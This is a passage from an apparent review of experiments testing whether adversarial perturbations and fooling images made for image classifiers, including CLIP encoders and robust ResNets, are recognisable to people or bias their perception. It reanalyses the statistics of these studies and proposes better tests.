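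| Pictures and choice | People analysed | People above chance | Pictures above chance | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract designs: machine's label or a random one | 185 | 98% | 94% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Abstract designs: machine's first or second choice | 181 | 91% | 71% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Abstract designs: guess the machine's label from 48 | 161 | 88% | 79% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
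| Abstract designs: "What is this?", 48 labels | 174 | 90% | 81% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Static: match a label to one of 8 pictures | 167 | 81% | 100% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits: choose among the 9 other digits | 164 | 89% | 73% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a noise patch: two labels | 195 | 87% | 100% | 73.5% | 50% |
| Textured 3D objects: two labels | 368 | 83% | 78% | 59.6% | 50% |

People do clearly better than guessing in every row. The two experiments with 48 labels gave nearly the same average, so it made little difference whether people guessed the machine's answer or said what the picture was. A naming test of universal patterns can therefore ask "What is this?".

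Zhou and Firestone don't claim that their participants spontaneously recognised the objects. They think people would struggle without some idea of the possible labels. They also point out that people can see that a cloud looks like a dog without thinking it is one, whereas a classifier can't make that distinction.

### Why 90% of people can agree while being wrong 90% of the time

With 48 labels, about 90% of participants agreed with the machine by the first measure, yet they chose its label for only about one picture in ten. The first measure counts anyone who matches the machine on two or more of the 48 pictures, plus half of those who match it exactly once. Dujmović and colleagues worked out how blindfolded participants would do. If each answer is a random pick from 48 labels, the number of matches follows a binomial distribution, and the share who "agree" is

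$$\tfrac{1}{2}P(1) + P(2\text{ or more}) = 0.186 + 0.264 = 0.45.$$

So 45% of people who saw nothing would count as agreeing with the machine. All 335 real participants in these two experiments matched it on fewer than half of the pictures.

Agreement with the machine also varied widely between pictures. In the "What is this?" experiment, a majority of people chose the machine's label for only one of the 48 pictures, which was labelled "chainlink fence" and does look like one. For 21 pictures, agreement was at or below chance. On average, the machine's label was the tenth most popular answer.

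Dujmović and colleagues conclude that participants usually ruled out labels by colour or simple shape and then guessed. A little arithmetic shows how far that can take someone. Suppose a person can narrow each picture down to $m$ of the 48 labels, including the machine's, but no further. With all 48 labels on view, they are right with probability $1/m$. With the machine's label and one random foil, they are right with probability

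$$1 - \frac{m-1}{2 \times 47},$$

because they only have to guess when the foil is also among the $m$. For $m = 24$, that gives 4% with 48 labels and 76% with two. The real averages were 10% and 74%. Someone who can rule out only half of the labels can therefore do as well on the two-label task as the participants did. The higher score with 48 labels probably comes from the few pictures that really do look like their label.

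### Changing the foils and the pictures

The reanalysis suggests that people's agreement with the machine should depend heavily on which alternative labels they are offered. Dujmović and colleagues tested this with ten of the abstract designs and four labels for each, so chance was 25%. One group of 100 people got random alternatives and agreed with the machine 49.8% of the time. Another 100 got alternatives that shared some visible feature with the picture, and they agreed 28.5% of the time. For an orange curve that the network labelled "volcano", these alternatives were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". The network was more than 99% confident in its label with all 1,000 ImageNet labels available.

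People's agreement with the network also depended on which picture they saw. The evolutionary algorithm had produced five pictures for each label, and 100 people first picked the ones that looked most and least like the label. New participants then saw either the best or the worst picture for each label, with random foils. The network was equally confident about both sets, but people agreed with it far more often than chance on the best pictures and less often than chance on the worst. The selection guaranteed some difference between the sets, but not that agreement on the worst pictures would fall below chance.

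For fooling images made for networks that read handwritten digits, people agreed with the networks' labels at chance level on the static-like images and barely above chance on the more regular ones. The researchers also made new static-like pictures by starting from random noise and following the gradients of AlexNet and ResNet-18. When people chose which of three such pictures matched a label, they performed at chance overall, and no single picture did significantly better. Pictures that look like static can still differ in how much people can make out. Zhou and Firestone had found some agreement on static-like pictures made by an evolutionary algorithm, and on close inspection they noticed a small "object" near the middle of many of them.

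In their last experiment, Dujmović and colleagues used 20 pictures to which at least nine of ten networks gave the same label. People still chose that label well above chance when the foils were random, but slightly below chance when the foils were competitive. The below-chance result is less surprising given that the researchers chose the competitive foils with the help of 20 other people who had typed what they saw in each picture, so these foils were close to what people spontaneously see. But this also means that what people spontaneously see differs from the networks' labels, and participants agreed with one another more than with the networks.

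### What carries over to universal patterns

Both studies support the claim that people can often tell which of several labels a classifier gave a strange picture, especially if the other labels fit poorly. This falls well short of showing that people recognize the object in the picture. If 75% of participants matched a "bird" pattern to "bird" rather than to a random label, the pattern might contain a clear bird, or just a few curved shapes that rule out "truck". Asking participants to type their own labels, or giving them more plausible wrong labels to choose from, would help distinguish these possibilities.

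The results also show that two pictures from the same algorithm, with the same label and the same confidence, can differ completely in how recognisable they are. A test of universal patterns should therefore use several patterns for each class and report the result for each one. Otherwise, one very clear pattern, like the chainlink fence, could account for most of the average.

People may fail to recognise anything in a perturbation because their eyesight isn't sharp enough to see it. In a famous example, a faint perturbation makes a network label a photograph of a panda "gibbon". Zhou and Firestone doubt that people could see a gibbon there, because such changes are often too small to show on a monitor. Dujmović and colleagues reply that poor acuity can't be the main reason people and networks disagree, since the same algorithm makes both recognisable and unrecognisable pictures, and networks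 also err on changes that anyone can see. A naming test largely avoids this dispute because it amplifies the patterns, so faintness wouldn't explain why participants recognised nothing in them.

Zhou and Firestone also conjecture that people should tend to see a resemblance to the target class if an attack's noise is visible, works robustly and transfers to other systems, and if the attacked system recognises objects as well as people do. Universal patterns only partly meet these conditions. They are visible when amplified and work on many photographs, but their target labels rarely transfer to other networks, as the sea lion patterns showed. The experiment with pictures that fooled nine of ten networks is evidence against the conjecture, although those pictures weren't universal perturbations.

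### Buildings, text and cheese

The patterns that Huang and colleagues made from CLIP encoders are the clearest reported case of people and models interpreting a universal perturbation differently. The patterns are untargeted, meaning that the optimisation uses no label and only makes an encoder's internal representation of the perturbed photograph as different as possible from that of the plain one. Even so, the researchers saw building-like structures in many of the patterns, mixed with marks that look like text but don't spell anything. This surprised them because earlier untargeted perturbations generally had no visible meaning.

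They then added patterns to seven collections of pictures and recorded how one of OpenAI's CLIP encoders labelled the altered pictures, using each collection's own list of labels. The encoder can work with any list because it compares the picture with each written label and picks the closest.

| Collection | Encoder's most common answers | Are there buildings on the list? |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | Ship 87.6%, airplane 8.6% | No |
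| CIFAR-100 (100 everyday classes) | Ray 99.2% | Yes |
| Food101 (dishes) | Cheese plate 16.7%, grilled cheese sandwich 14.6%, cheesecake 12.4% | No |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | Ice warning 76.0%, stop 4.3% | No |
| ImageNet | Jay 18.0%, dust jacket 3.4%, kuvasz (a dog) 2.9% | Yes |
| Stanford Cars (car models) | Bentley Arnage 9.8%, Honda Odyssey 8.0% | No |
| SUN397 (scenes) | Cheese factory 30.7%, trench 10.7%, discotheque 8.8% | Yes |

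Huang and colleagues conclude that the encoder associates the patterns with concepts unrelated to buildings, such as cheese. They suggest that the ice warning sign, which shows a snowflake, may have a cheese-like texture.

The last column weakens part of this evidence. On four of the collections, the encoder had no way to answer "building", so its answers there can't count as disagreement. CIFAR-100 gives much stronger evidence. Its list includes "castle", "house" and "skyscraper", yet the encoder called 99.2% of the perturbed pictures "ray", a kind of fish. On SUN397, the encoder's most common answer is at least a kind of building, though pictures with that label presumably tend to show a room full of vats or cheeses.

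Models gave a different result when they described images freely instead of choosing from a list of labels. Huang and colleagues also show captions from four systems for three photographs with an untargeted pattern added. For a photograph of a waterfall, one system described a book cover with a purple sky and a building, and another described a book cover with a city scene and some words. For a river in the mountains, one caption mentioned a book cover with a river and a building. None of the systems mentioned a building or a book when describing the photographs without the pattern. The researchers also saw buildings and text in the pattern, and the encoder's second choice on ImageNet was "dust jacket", the paper cover of a book. So the models may be picking up something close to what people see, which most of the label lists can't express. Three photographs can't settle this, but they suggest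 that "cheese" is a less complete account of what the models see.

A better comparison would show people and the encoder the pattern alone and ask both to choose from the same list, which would include "building", "page of text", "cheese", "ray" and "jay". It would also test the encoder with the pattern at several strengths, since amplified patterns are unlike anything in its training. Menn and colleagues, for instance, halved their perturbations before giving them to VGG-16 because this improved its accuracy.

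### Where the buildings come from

Huang and colleagues suspect that the buildings reflect the encoders' training pictures, because the patterns from encoders trained further on aerial and satellite photographs resembled such photographs even when the base set came from ImageNet.

This supports a link between training data and the look of the patterns, but it doesn't explain why the patterns for ordinary CLIP encoders resemble buildings in particular. Most of these encoders were trained on huge collections of web images whose contents nobody has described in detail. The researchers speculate that building-like shapes are especially good at disrupting encoders trained on such collections. They also mention that CLIP may blend concepts, which could explain the mixture of buildings and text.

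Clarity and effectiveness rose together as the pool of encoders grew. But when the researchers kept the pool at 16 encoders and changed only how many they used in each step, both stayed about the same. Clarity therefore seems to follow effectiveness rather than the amount of averaging in each step.

All of these readings are the researchers' own, and they knew which encoders had made each pattern. Naming tests could replace them fairly easily. To test the aerial readings, researchers could ask participants to sort a mixture of patterns from both types of encoder into "seen from above" and "other". To test how pool size affects clarity, they could compare how many people type "building" for patterns from pools of 16, 32 and 64 encoders.

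### Tabulating the two readings

A naming test gives two measures that researchers should distinguish: recognisability, the share of people who name the class a pattern was made for, and shared reading, the share who give the same answer as the model. An untargeted pattern isn't made for a particular class, so only shared reading has an obvious meaning for it.

Even for targeted patterns, agreeing with the network's label can differ from recognising the target. People who saw a zebra in Zhang and colleagues' striped "sea lion" pattern would agree with the network's label but fail to recognise the target. With the CLIP patterns, people might agree with one another that they see buildings while the encoder's label is "ray".

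A table comparing people's answers with the model's gives more information than either number alone. The invented example below has 60 patterns. Each pattern is counted once, in the row for the answer most people gave and the column for the answer the model gave when it received only the pattern.

| | Model: bird | Model: cheese | Model: building | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People: bird | 17 | 2 | 1 | 20 |
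| People: cheese | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| People: building | 2 | 30 | 3 | 35 |
| Total | 20 | 35 | 5 | 60 |

People and the model agree on the patterns along the diagonal, which is 23 of 60, or 38%. Some of that would happen by luck. If the two sets of answers were unrelated but had the same totals, the expected agreement would be

$$E = \frac{20\times20 + 5\times35 + 35\times5}{60^2} = 21\%.$$

Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, rescales the observed rate so that 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Here it is (0.383 − 0.208)/(1 − 0.208) = 0.22, which looks weak overall. But in the table, people and the model agree on 17 of the 20 patterns that people call birds, and the model calls 30 of the 35 "buildings" cheese. Such a consistent swap suggests that the model responds to something specific in those patterns. If its answers were spread over many labels, the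 patterns would probably just be confusing it. Researchers can look for what the model responds to by changing the texture and the outline separately.

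## Testing people with small perturbations made from ordinary classifiers

Researchers add unamplified perturbations to photographs to test whether the perturbations fool people, rather than whether people can recognise them. The main experiments of this kind with ordinary classifiers used image-specific perturbations, not universal ones.

### Photographs shown for a fifteenth of a second

A perturbation that fools many known networks is more likely to fool an unfamiliar one. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, treated the human visual system as one more unfamiliar network. They computed each perturbation against ten ImageNet networks at once, using the combined probability

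$$P_{\text{ens}}(y \mid x) \propto \exp\left(\frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10} \log P_k(y \mid x)\right),$$

where $P_k$ is the probability that network $k$ gives to class $y$. A single network that finds the target class very unlikely pulls this number down sharply, so the attack has to win over all ten.

The researchers also added a layer that imitates the retina. People see sharply only near the centre of their gaze, so the layer blurs a picture more and more towards its edges. A perturbation that depends on fine detail in a corner wouldn't survive the blurring, and a person looking at the centre couldn't see it either.

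The 38 participants sat 61 cm from a screen. Each photograph appeared for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), followed by ten masks (high-contrast random patterns) for 20 milliseconds each. Participants then pressed one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog". Elsayed and colleagues kept the display short because people make some mistakes at that speed even on unaltered photographs, so a weak influence can show up as a change in the error rate. They also wanted to leave less time for later stages of visual processing to send feedback to earlier ones, since the ten networks have no such feedback.

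The second reason now looks weaker. *Behavioral differences between humans and machines arise early in visual processing* (Klein, Brendel and Wichmann, 2026) examines which individual pictures people and networks find hard. As the title indicates, it traces the differences to early processing, so cutting off people's later processing may not make them much more like networks.

### The flipped perturbation and the missing answer

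Elsayed and colleagues used three groups of photographs: pets (cats and dogs), hazards (spiders and snakes) and vegetables (broccoli and cabbage). Some photographs were unaltered. Others had a perturbation towards the other class in their group, with an ℓ∞ budget of 32 on a 0–255 pixel scale, which is enough to notice on a screen. A third set had the same kind of perturbation flipped upside down.

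Turning a perturbation upside down keeps its size and texture but destroys its alignment with the photograph. On two networks that the researchers left out of the ensemble, upright perturbations produced the target label on 57–89% of photographs and flipped ones on at most 1.5%. If people made as many mistakes with flipped perturbations as with upright ones, the perturbations would just be making the photographs harder to see.

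Most participants were less accurate with the upright perturbation.

| Group | Participants | Less accurate than on plain photographs | Less accurate than with the flipped perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 35 | 29 | 22 |
| Hazards | 24 | 19 | 16 |
| Vegetables | 32 | 21 | 23 |

The difference between upright and flipped perturbations was highly significant for pets and vegetables (p < 0.001) and borderline for hazards (p = 0.05). *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) also reports this experiment and estimates that the upright perturbations raised the error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points. The test seems to treat the 91 combinations of person and group as separate people, although only 38 people took part, so the true range is probably somewhat wider.

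People may make more mistakes on cats because the cats are harder to make out, even if they don't look like dogs. With only two buttons, anyone who can't make out the cat will sometimes press "dog". Elsayed and colleagues therefore added a condition in which both answers were wrong. A participant sorting cats from dogs might see an aeroplane, perturbed towards one of those two classes with a slightly larger budget of 40. Half of these photographs were perturbed towards each class, so someone who always pressed "cat" would match the target exactly half the time.

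Participants chose the class the perturbation was aimed at significantly more than half the time in all three groups. The effect was strongest for hazards and weakest for vegetables. It was significant among the quicker answers but not among the slower ones, which Elsayed and colleagues interpret as people being more confident when the perturbation had worked. The preference for the targeted class is better evidence of a perceptual bias than the extra mistakes, because merely degrading a picture of an aeroplane would not lead people to choose "dog" over "cat".

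### Two copies of one photograph

A change of 32 levels is large by the standards of research on adversarial examples, and people rarely look at anything for as little as 63 milliseconds. Veerabadran and colleagues wanted to use smaller changes and give people unlimited time to look. But someone who has time to look at a picture of a vase will answer "vase", even with a faint pattern added to it.

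The researchers avoided this problem by showing two copies of the same photograph side by side, each with a different perturbation, and asking which looked more like a cat. The vase appears in both copies, so it can't be the reason for choosing one over the other. The pair stayed on the screen until the participant chose. The researchers made the perturbations using an ensemble of six networks, with ℓ∞ budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16 on a 0–255 scale. Participants worked online on their own screens, so the researchers optimised the perturbed pictures to keep their effect on the networks when rotated, shrunk or shifted.

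They ran three versions, each with roughly 100 people for every class or pair of classes.

In the *same-class* version, the question was about the class the photograph already showed. One copy of a cat photograph had a perturbation that made the networks more confident in "cat", and the other had one that made them less confident. The question is natural, but people could choose the first copy just because its perturbation sharpened the cat's outline.

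In the *mirrored* version, the photograph showed something else. One copy carried a perturbation towards "cat", and the other carried the same perturbation reversed left to right. Veerabadran and colleagues consider this a stricter control than turning it upside down, since the left and right sides of a photograph tend to be more alike than the top and bottom. (A mirrored universal pattern should still work on the network, so a test of one would need a different control.)

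In the *two-target* version, one copy carried a perturbation towards "cat" and the other a perturbation towards "truck". In some blocks of trials the question was which copy looked more like a cat, and in others which looked more like a truck. Suppose a participant likes the "cat" copy for some reason unrelated to the question, perhaps because it is a little crisper, and picks it with probability $q$ every time. This participant agrees with the networks with probability $q$ on the cat question and $1-q$ on the truck question, which averages

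$$\frac{q + (1-q)}{2} = \frac{1}{2}.$$

So a fixed preference cancels out, however strong it is. Only answers that change with the question can raise the average above 50%. The question is odd, though, and participants may interpret "more cat-like" differently when both pictures plainly show an omelette.

| Version | Classes | Participants | Choices in the predicted direction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
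| Same-class | Cat, dog, bird, bottle | 389 | 53–55% |
| Mirrored | Cat, dog, bird, bottle | 396 | 55–57% |
| Two-target | Sheep/chair, dog/bottle, cat/truck, elephant/clock | 389 | 55–57% |

These figures average over the four budgets, and guessing would give 50%. The bias grew with the budget and varied by class, but it was reliably above chance for every class and every pair. The researchers also found little sign that a few unusual photographs produced the two-target result.

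### How small the bias is

At a budget of 2, people in the two-target version chose the predicted copy on 52% of trials. Given the same two options, a neural network that wasn't used to make the perturbations chose it on 85.3%.

Cohen's $d$, which divides the average shift by the spread between participants, was 0.18 at this budget. That is conventionally a small effect, but much of the spread comes from the small number of answers per person. Everyone completed 96 trials, not counting eight attention checks. If these were divided evenly among the four budgets, each person made 24 choices at a budget of 2, and pure guessing would scatter their scores with a standard deviation of

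$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{24}} \approx 0.10.$$

A shift of 2 percentage points is about a fifth of that. For one person, it means making the predicted choice 12.5 times out of 24 instead of 12, which nobody could detect. But 389 people made about 9,300 choices, and if they were all guessing, the standard error of their average would be about half a point. The shift is roughly four standard errors, close to the 3.45 in the researchers' own test. This is good evidence for a bias in the average, but the experiment can't identify any particular person or choice that the perturbation affected.

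The budget-2 results were similar in the other two versions ($d$ of 0.18 and 0.20). Inattention pulls all of these figures towards 50%, since people who click without looking are right half the time. Veerabadran and colleagues excluded participants who failed attention checks, and they think inattention explains only a small part of the gap between people and networks.

They also checked whether the photographs that influenced people most were the ones that influenced a network most. For a network that hadn't been used to make the perturbations, the correlations were 0.13 in the same-class version, 0.29 in the mirrored version and 0.18 in the two-target version. All three are significant but low. Random variation in people's choices must lower them somewhat, but even so, a network's response to a particular pair poorly predicts how people will respond to it.

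The evidence comes largely from one team. The 2018 and 2023 papers share seven authors and report the same brief-display experiment, so they don't provide two independent demonstrations of that effect. Independent replications of the paired experiments are hard to find. The team has put participants' answers online, so others can reanalyse them. *Author Correction* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2024) fixed picture credits and added missing references.

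### Blur, hidden parts and guesswork

People might choose the predicted copy without seeing anything cat-like in it. The simplest possibility is that the copy looks sharper. Sharpening alone could explain the same-class result, because a sharper photograph of a cat is a better picture of one. But if sharpening only makes one copy more attractive, it can't explain the two-target result, because that preference would cancel out.

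A subtler form of this explanation still fits the results. Trucks have long, straight edges and cats have soft fur, so a perturbation that hardens edges might make any photograph slightly more truck-like. People's answers would then change with the question, as predicted, without anyone seeing part of a truck. Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that people and networks are both sensitive to subtle statistical regularities in natural photographs, and a link between trucks and hard edges would be one such regularity. The experiments therefore support a shared cue for "truck", though not necessarily a recognisable part such as a wheel or windscreen.

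Perturbations might also cover up important parts of the photograph. The flipped control can't rule this out, because flipping moves the strongest changes elsewhere. An upright perturbation could obscure a dog's muzzle, for example, while the flipped one falls on the grass. To check, the researchers repeated the cat-and-dog task without a time limit. People got 13.5% of the photographs wrong with upright perturbations and 8.9% with flipped ones. Veerabadran and colleagues accept that hidden regions may account for some of the brief-display effect. This explanation works less well for the aeroplanes, and worse still for the paired photographs, because hiding part of a vase doesn't obviously make it look more like a cat than a truck, and a change of two levels can hardly hide anything.

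Visible distortion is a particular concern in the mirrored version because a perturbation can be easier to see on a photograph than its mirror image, even though both contain the same pixel changes. In a separate experiment, people found the copies with the unmirrored perturbation more distorted. Someone puzzled by the question might therefore pick the odder-looking copy. However, the researchers report that choices in the mirrored version didn't follow perceived distortion, and they found no convincing evidence that conspicuous perturbations, such as texture in a clear sky, influenced people more than inconspicuous ones.

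Participants may also have guessed what the experimenter wanted, which is harder to exclude. The instructions asked them to rely on their own perception but also told them that the researchers would compare their answers with a machine's. Dujmović and colleagues showed with fooling images that people can agree with a machine by making educated guesses from colour or simple shapes. At a budget of 16, a participant might notice a faint curve like an ear and choose that copy because it seems "right", even if the vase looks no more like a cat than before. Asking two questions doesn't remove such guesses, because the guesses also change with the question.

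This explanation is less plausible at a budget of 2. Elsayed and Mozer (2024) say in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* that participants typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily. They suggest that participants were using signals too weak to notice, an effect that other research on perception has often found. If so, participants weren't consciously working out the desired answer, although their reported feelings are only indirect evidence of that.

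The setting can affect how people choose. In his conference talk *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*, Sohl-Dickstein (2023), one of the researchers, showed the audience a pair with a budget of 2 and asked for a show of hands. He estimated that about 50% more people chose the predicted copy than the other one, a split of roughly 60 to 40, compared with 52 to 48 in the experiment. The audience had just heard that adversarial examples transfer to people and could see one another's hands.

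### Self-attention models and edges

Veerabadran and colleagues also tested whether some networks produce perturbations that influence people more. They compared convolutional networks, which scan a picture with small filters and combine the results layer by layer, with self-attention networks, which cut a picture into patches and combine information across all of them. Convolutional networks were partly inspired by the visual system, so one might expect their perturbations to influence people more. The two models had the same training data and nearly the same accuracy on ImageNet (86.3% and 86.6%).

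In this experiment, both copies of a photograph were perturbed towards the same class, one using the convolutional model and the other using the self-attention model, with an ℓ∞ budget of 16 on a 0–255 scale. The 396 participants chose the self-attention copy as the more cat-like (or dog-like, bird-like or bottle-like) about 60–63% of the time. This preference was much stronger than the average in any of the three paired versions above.

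The self-attention perturbations tended to follow edges in the photograph. An edge detector run on the perturbations alone found significantly more edges in those from the self-attention model. People chose the copy with more edges more often when the difference in edges was greater, but the correlation was only 0.16. The self-attention model also relied somewhat more on shape, scoring 46.9% on a test of shape against texture, compared with 41.7% for the convolutional model. The two sets of pictures did not differ clearly in brightness or contrast.

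Veerabadran and colleagues suggest that self-attention models represent pictures more as people do, but this experiment could not rule out a fixed preference for one kind of perturbation. Both copies had the same target, so participants who simply favoured the perturbation with more visible structure would choose the self-attention copy whichever class the question named. The researchers also tested each model separately with two targets, which cancels such a preference, and the self-attention advantage almost disappeared. People chose the predicted copy 52.5% of the time with self-attention perturbations and 51.5% with convolutional ones, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.062). This controlled comparison gives little reason to think that self-attention perturbations carry a much stronger class signal for people.

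Edges may still be important to how these perturbations work. Elsayed and colleagues noticed in 2018 that their perturbations often broke up or strengthened the edges of objects, altered texture, or used dark areas, where a small change is easier to see. They didn't test these observations. If the perturbations influence people by aligning with edges, the result may not carry over to universal perturbations, which can't be matched to each photograph's edges.

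In 2018 the researchers suspected that the blurring layer imitating the retina was important, partly because a cat photograph perturbed without it looked less like a dog to them. In later experiments, they found that adding the layer did not reliably increase people's bias. The number of networks seemed to them to matter too, because the same cat looked less like a dog as the ensemble shrank from ten networks to one. That impression also comes from a single photograph, which they chose because the cat already looked rather like a dog.

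### A biased choice and a wrong name

People can show a perceptual bias and still be certain that both pictures show a vase. As a rough model, suppose the vase contributes 100 units of evidence for "vase" and the perturbation adds one unit for "cat". When people name the picture, the evidence for "vase" is 100 times stronger. When they compare two copies, the vase contributes equally to both, so the one unit for "cat" is the only systematic difference. The comparison can therefore reveal a weak influence, but we can infer little from a reliable bias about what people would call either picture.

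Veerabadran and colleagues report that people made "relatively few errors" when naming single perturbed pictures, even at a budget of 16. In the untimed cat-and-dog task, which used twice that budget, people still correctly classified 86.5% of the photographs with upright perturbations, less than five percentage points below their accuracy with flipped ones. In the original cat-and-dog experiment, the two networks kept out of the ensemble classified only 8.7% and 6.0% correctly.

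Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write that perturbations from ordinary networks fool people only when time is short, whereas those from robust networks can fool them even with extra time. For wrong names, the claim about ordinary networks fairly summarizes the 2018 paper, which says that its perturbations generally didn't change what people with unlimited time called a picture. People still made some extra errors in the untimed task, though hidden regions may explain them. For biased choices, the claim is wrong, because people showed a bias in all three paired versions with unlimited viewing time.

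A shared bias also doesn't mean that people and networks divide pictures into classes in the same way. Reznik and colleagues point out that a perturbation can transfer between two systems that correspond only partly. A person and a network might both treat hard edges as slight evidence for "truck" and still disagree about which pictures show trucks. The paired experiments measure a small shift in a common direction, but they don't locate the point at which a person would change the label, and people rarely reached that point with perturbations this small.

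Elsayed and colleagues worry that someone could alter a politician's photograph to make the person look less trustworthy, and Veerabadran and colleagues note that an effect too weak to matter for one viewer could be reliable across a population. Neither paper tested judgements of trustworthiness. The 52% figure also comes from a task in which the photograph couldn't guide the answer, whereas a voter looking at a politician can use the face, the caption and what they already know.

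## Testing people with perturbations made from robust classifiers

Perturbations made from ordinary classifiers can bias people's choices by a few percentage points, but people still name most of the pictures correctly. Those made from robust classifiers can make people name a picture differently. These perturbations are fairly large, though, so it isn't obvious whether people are being fooled or are correctly naming a picture that now shows something else.

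### Nine categories in a fifth of a second

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, made image-specific perturbations with four versions of the ResNet-50 network. One was ordinary, and the other three were trained to resist perturbations with ℓ2 norms of up to 1, 3 and 10, measured on pixel values from 0 to 1. The researchers focused on perturbations with norms of up to 30 because they estimated that people still recognise objects after random changes of that size. For comparison, two ImageNet photographs typically differ by about 130.

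The 119 participants worked online. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a blank grey screen and then nine buttons: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect. Participants could take as long as they liked to press one. The pictures were easier to see than in Elsayed and colleagues' experiment because they stayed on the screen about three times as long and no mask followed them. The researchers mixed in blue circles and triangles to estimate how often each person pressed a button at random, and corrected for this.

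The robust network with a training budget of 3 gave the strongest results. With untargeted perturbations at a budget of 30, about 90% of people's answers differed from the original category. With targeted perturbations, people chose the target about 60% of the time, compared with the 11% expected from guessing.

The 90% figure is less informative than it looks, because someone who presses one of nine buttons at random misses the original category 89% of the time. A perturbation that only made pictures unrecognisable would therefore produce about the same figure. The targeted result rules this out as the whole explanation, since people who couldn't tell what they were looking at would have no reason to choose the target.

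Two comparisons show that the size of the change can't explain the result either. Perturbations from the ordinary network, with the same budgets, had no targeted effect on people. Nor did blending the photograph with one from the target category, which stayed at the baseline for all budgets up to 30. (At that budget, a blend can move less than a quarter of the typical distance between two photographs.)

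The effect held across a range of pictures and viewing times. The targeted rate was 51% for photographs of the same animals from another source, 55% for arbitrary photographs from the internet and social media, and 70% when the starting picture was pure noise. The untargeted effect changed little for viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds. The network trained with a budget of 1 was much less effective than those trained with larger budgets. People chose the target on more than 10% of trials once the perturbation budget reached about 9 for the network trained with a budget of 3, and about 11 for the one trained with a budget of 10.

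People were still less sensitive than networks. Nobody can compute gradients through a person's visual system, so the fair comparison is with a network that the attacker couldn't inspect either. Gaziv and colleagues (2023) used a second copy of the robust network, trained from a different random start. The perturbation budget had to be about twice as large to reduce people's accuracy as much as this copy's.

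This comes much closer to fooling people in the stronger sense than the paired-choice experiments do. But the participants had to choose from nine labels, including the target, so a person who saw a dog with an odd, beak-like nose might choose "bird" without believing the picture showed a bird.

### Has the picture simply changed?

If a perturbation draws a bird's head onto a dog, a viewer who answers "bird" may be describing the new picture correctly. Similarly, if someone changes a 1 on a cheque to a 7, the bank clerk who reads "7" has been deceived about what the customer wrote but hasn't misread the cheque.

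The budgets are large enough for this to be a serious objection. In *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2022), the researchers cite an argument by Tramèr and colleagues that an attacker with an ℓ2 budget above 20 (pixels 0–1) needs no model of human vision at all, because pasting in a target object would be enough. A little arithmetic supports this. Changing all three colour values of $n$ pixels by an amount $c$ uses up

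$$\|\delta\|_2 = c\sqrt{3n}.$$

An attacker with a budget of 30 who changes pixels by half the brightness range ($c = 0.5$) can change 1,200 of them, or a square of about 35 × 35. This is 2.4% of a 224 × 224 picture, which is probably enough for a small but recognisable bird. The blending comparison doesn't test this strategy, because it spreads the change over the whole picture. A better comparison would paste a small picture of the target object into each photograph, using the same budget.

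Even if the picture has changed, the experiment shows that the robust network's gradients, unlike the ordinary network's, indicated which changes would make people see a bird. The robust network did this without being trained on people's responses to perturbed pictures.

Perturbations can also push people towards the right answer, which avoids the objection that the label has changed. *L-WISE* (Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues, 2024) used a robust network to raise the score of the class a photograph already showed. People sorting animals into 16 categories became more accurate as the ℓ2 budget grew. Standard image enhancements didn't help, even though they changed the pictures more. A perturbation that only damaged the photographs would have made people less accurate.

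Talbot and colleagues also taught beginners to recognise unfamiliar categories, such as species of moth. The training began with easier, enhanced pictures and gradually became harder. On new, unaltered pictures, these learners beat chance by a margin 33–72% larger than the control group's. The method also selected easier pictures, so the improvement didn't come from the perturbations alone.

### Pictures that mislead a robust model and people

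If perturbations can change what a picture shows, some of the answers counted as a robust classifier's mistakes may be correct. Bartoldson and colleagues checked this on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Their best robust network classified 73.71% of the 10,000 attacked test pictures correctly, a record at the time. Three members of the research team then labelled the other 2,629 attacked pictures, marking their confidence as high or low, and also labelled the original pictures. OpenAI's GPT-4 labelled the same 2,629 attacked pictures.

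On the attacked versions, the three people's accuracy was about 25% lower than on the originals. Bartoldson and colleagues counted a picture as valid if at least two of the four labellers gave its original label, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 pictures (28%) were invalid. They divided these into two groups:

- In 39% of the invalid pictures, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer. The researchers call these pictures deceptive. An attacked horse, for example, looked like a dog.
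- The rest were ambiguous and didn't clearly show any object.

Roughly 280 pictures, or about one in nine of those that fooled the network, were deceptive. Strong attacks on a robust network therefore mislead people fairly often, but people can still recognise the original class in most of the pictures the network gets wrong.

Each colour value changed by at most 8 of 255 levels, compared with an average of about 20 at Gaziv and colleagues' (2023) largest main budget. But CIFAR-10 pictures are only 32 pixels wide, and many are hard to make out even unaltered. There were also few labellers, and they knew the study's purpose.

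Bartoldson and colleagues had another reason to suspect that some of the test pictures were impossible to label correctly. They trained many robust networks of different sizes on different amounts of data, and extrapolated that accuracy under attack would level off near 90%, even with unlimited computing power. If people would correctly label every attacked picture that the network got right, their average accuracy on the whole test would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. The match is suggestive, but it relies on that assumption and on an extrapolation far beyond the networks they trained.

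### What counts as an adversarial example

A standard robustness test counts an attack as successful if the perturbed picture $x'$ stays within the budget and the classifier no longer gives the original label $y$:

$$\|x' - x\|_p \le \varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad C(x') \neq y.$$

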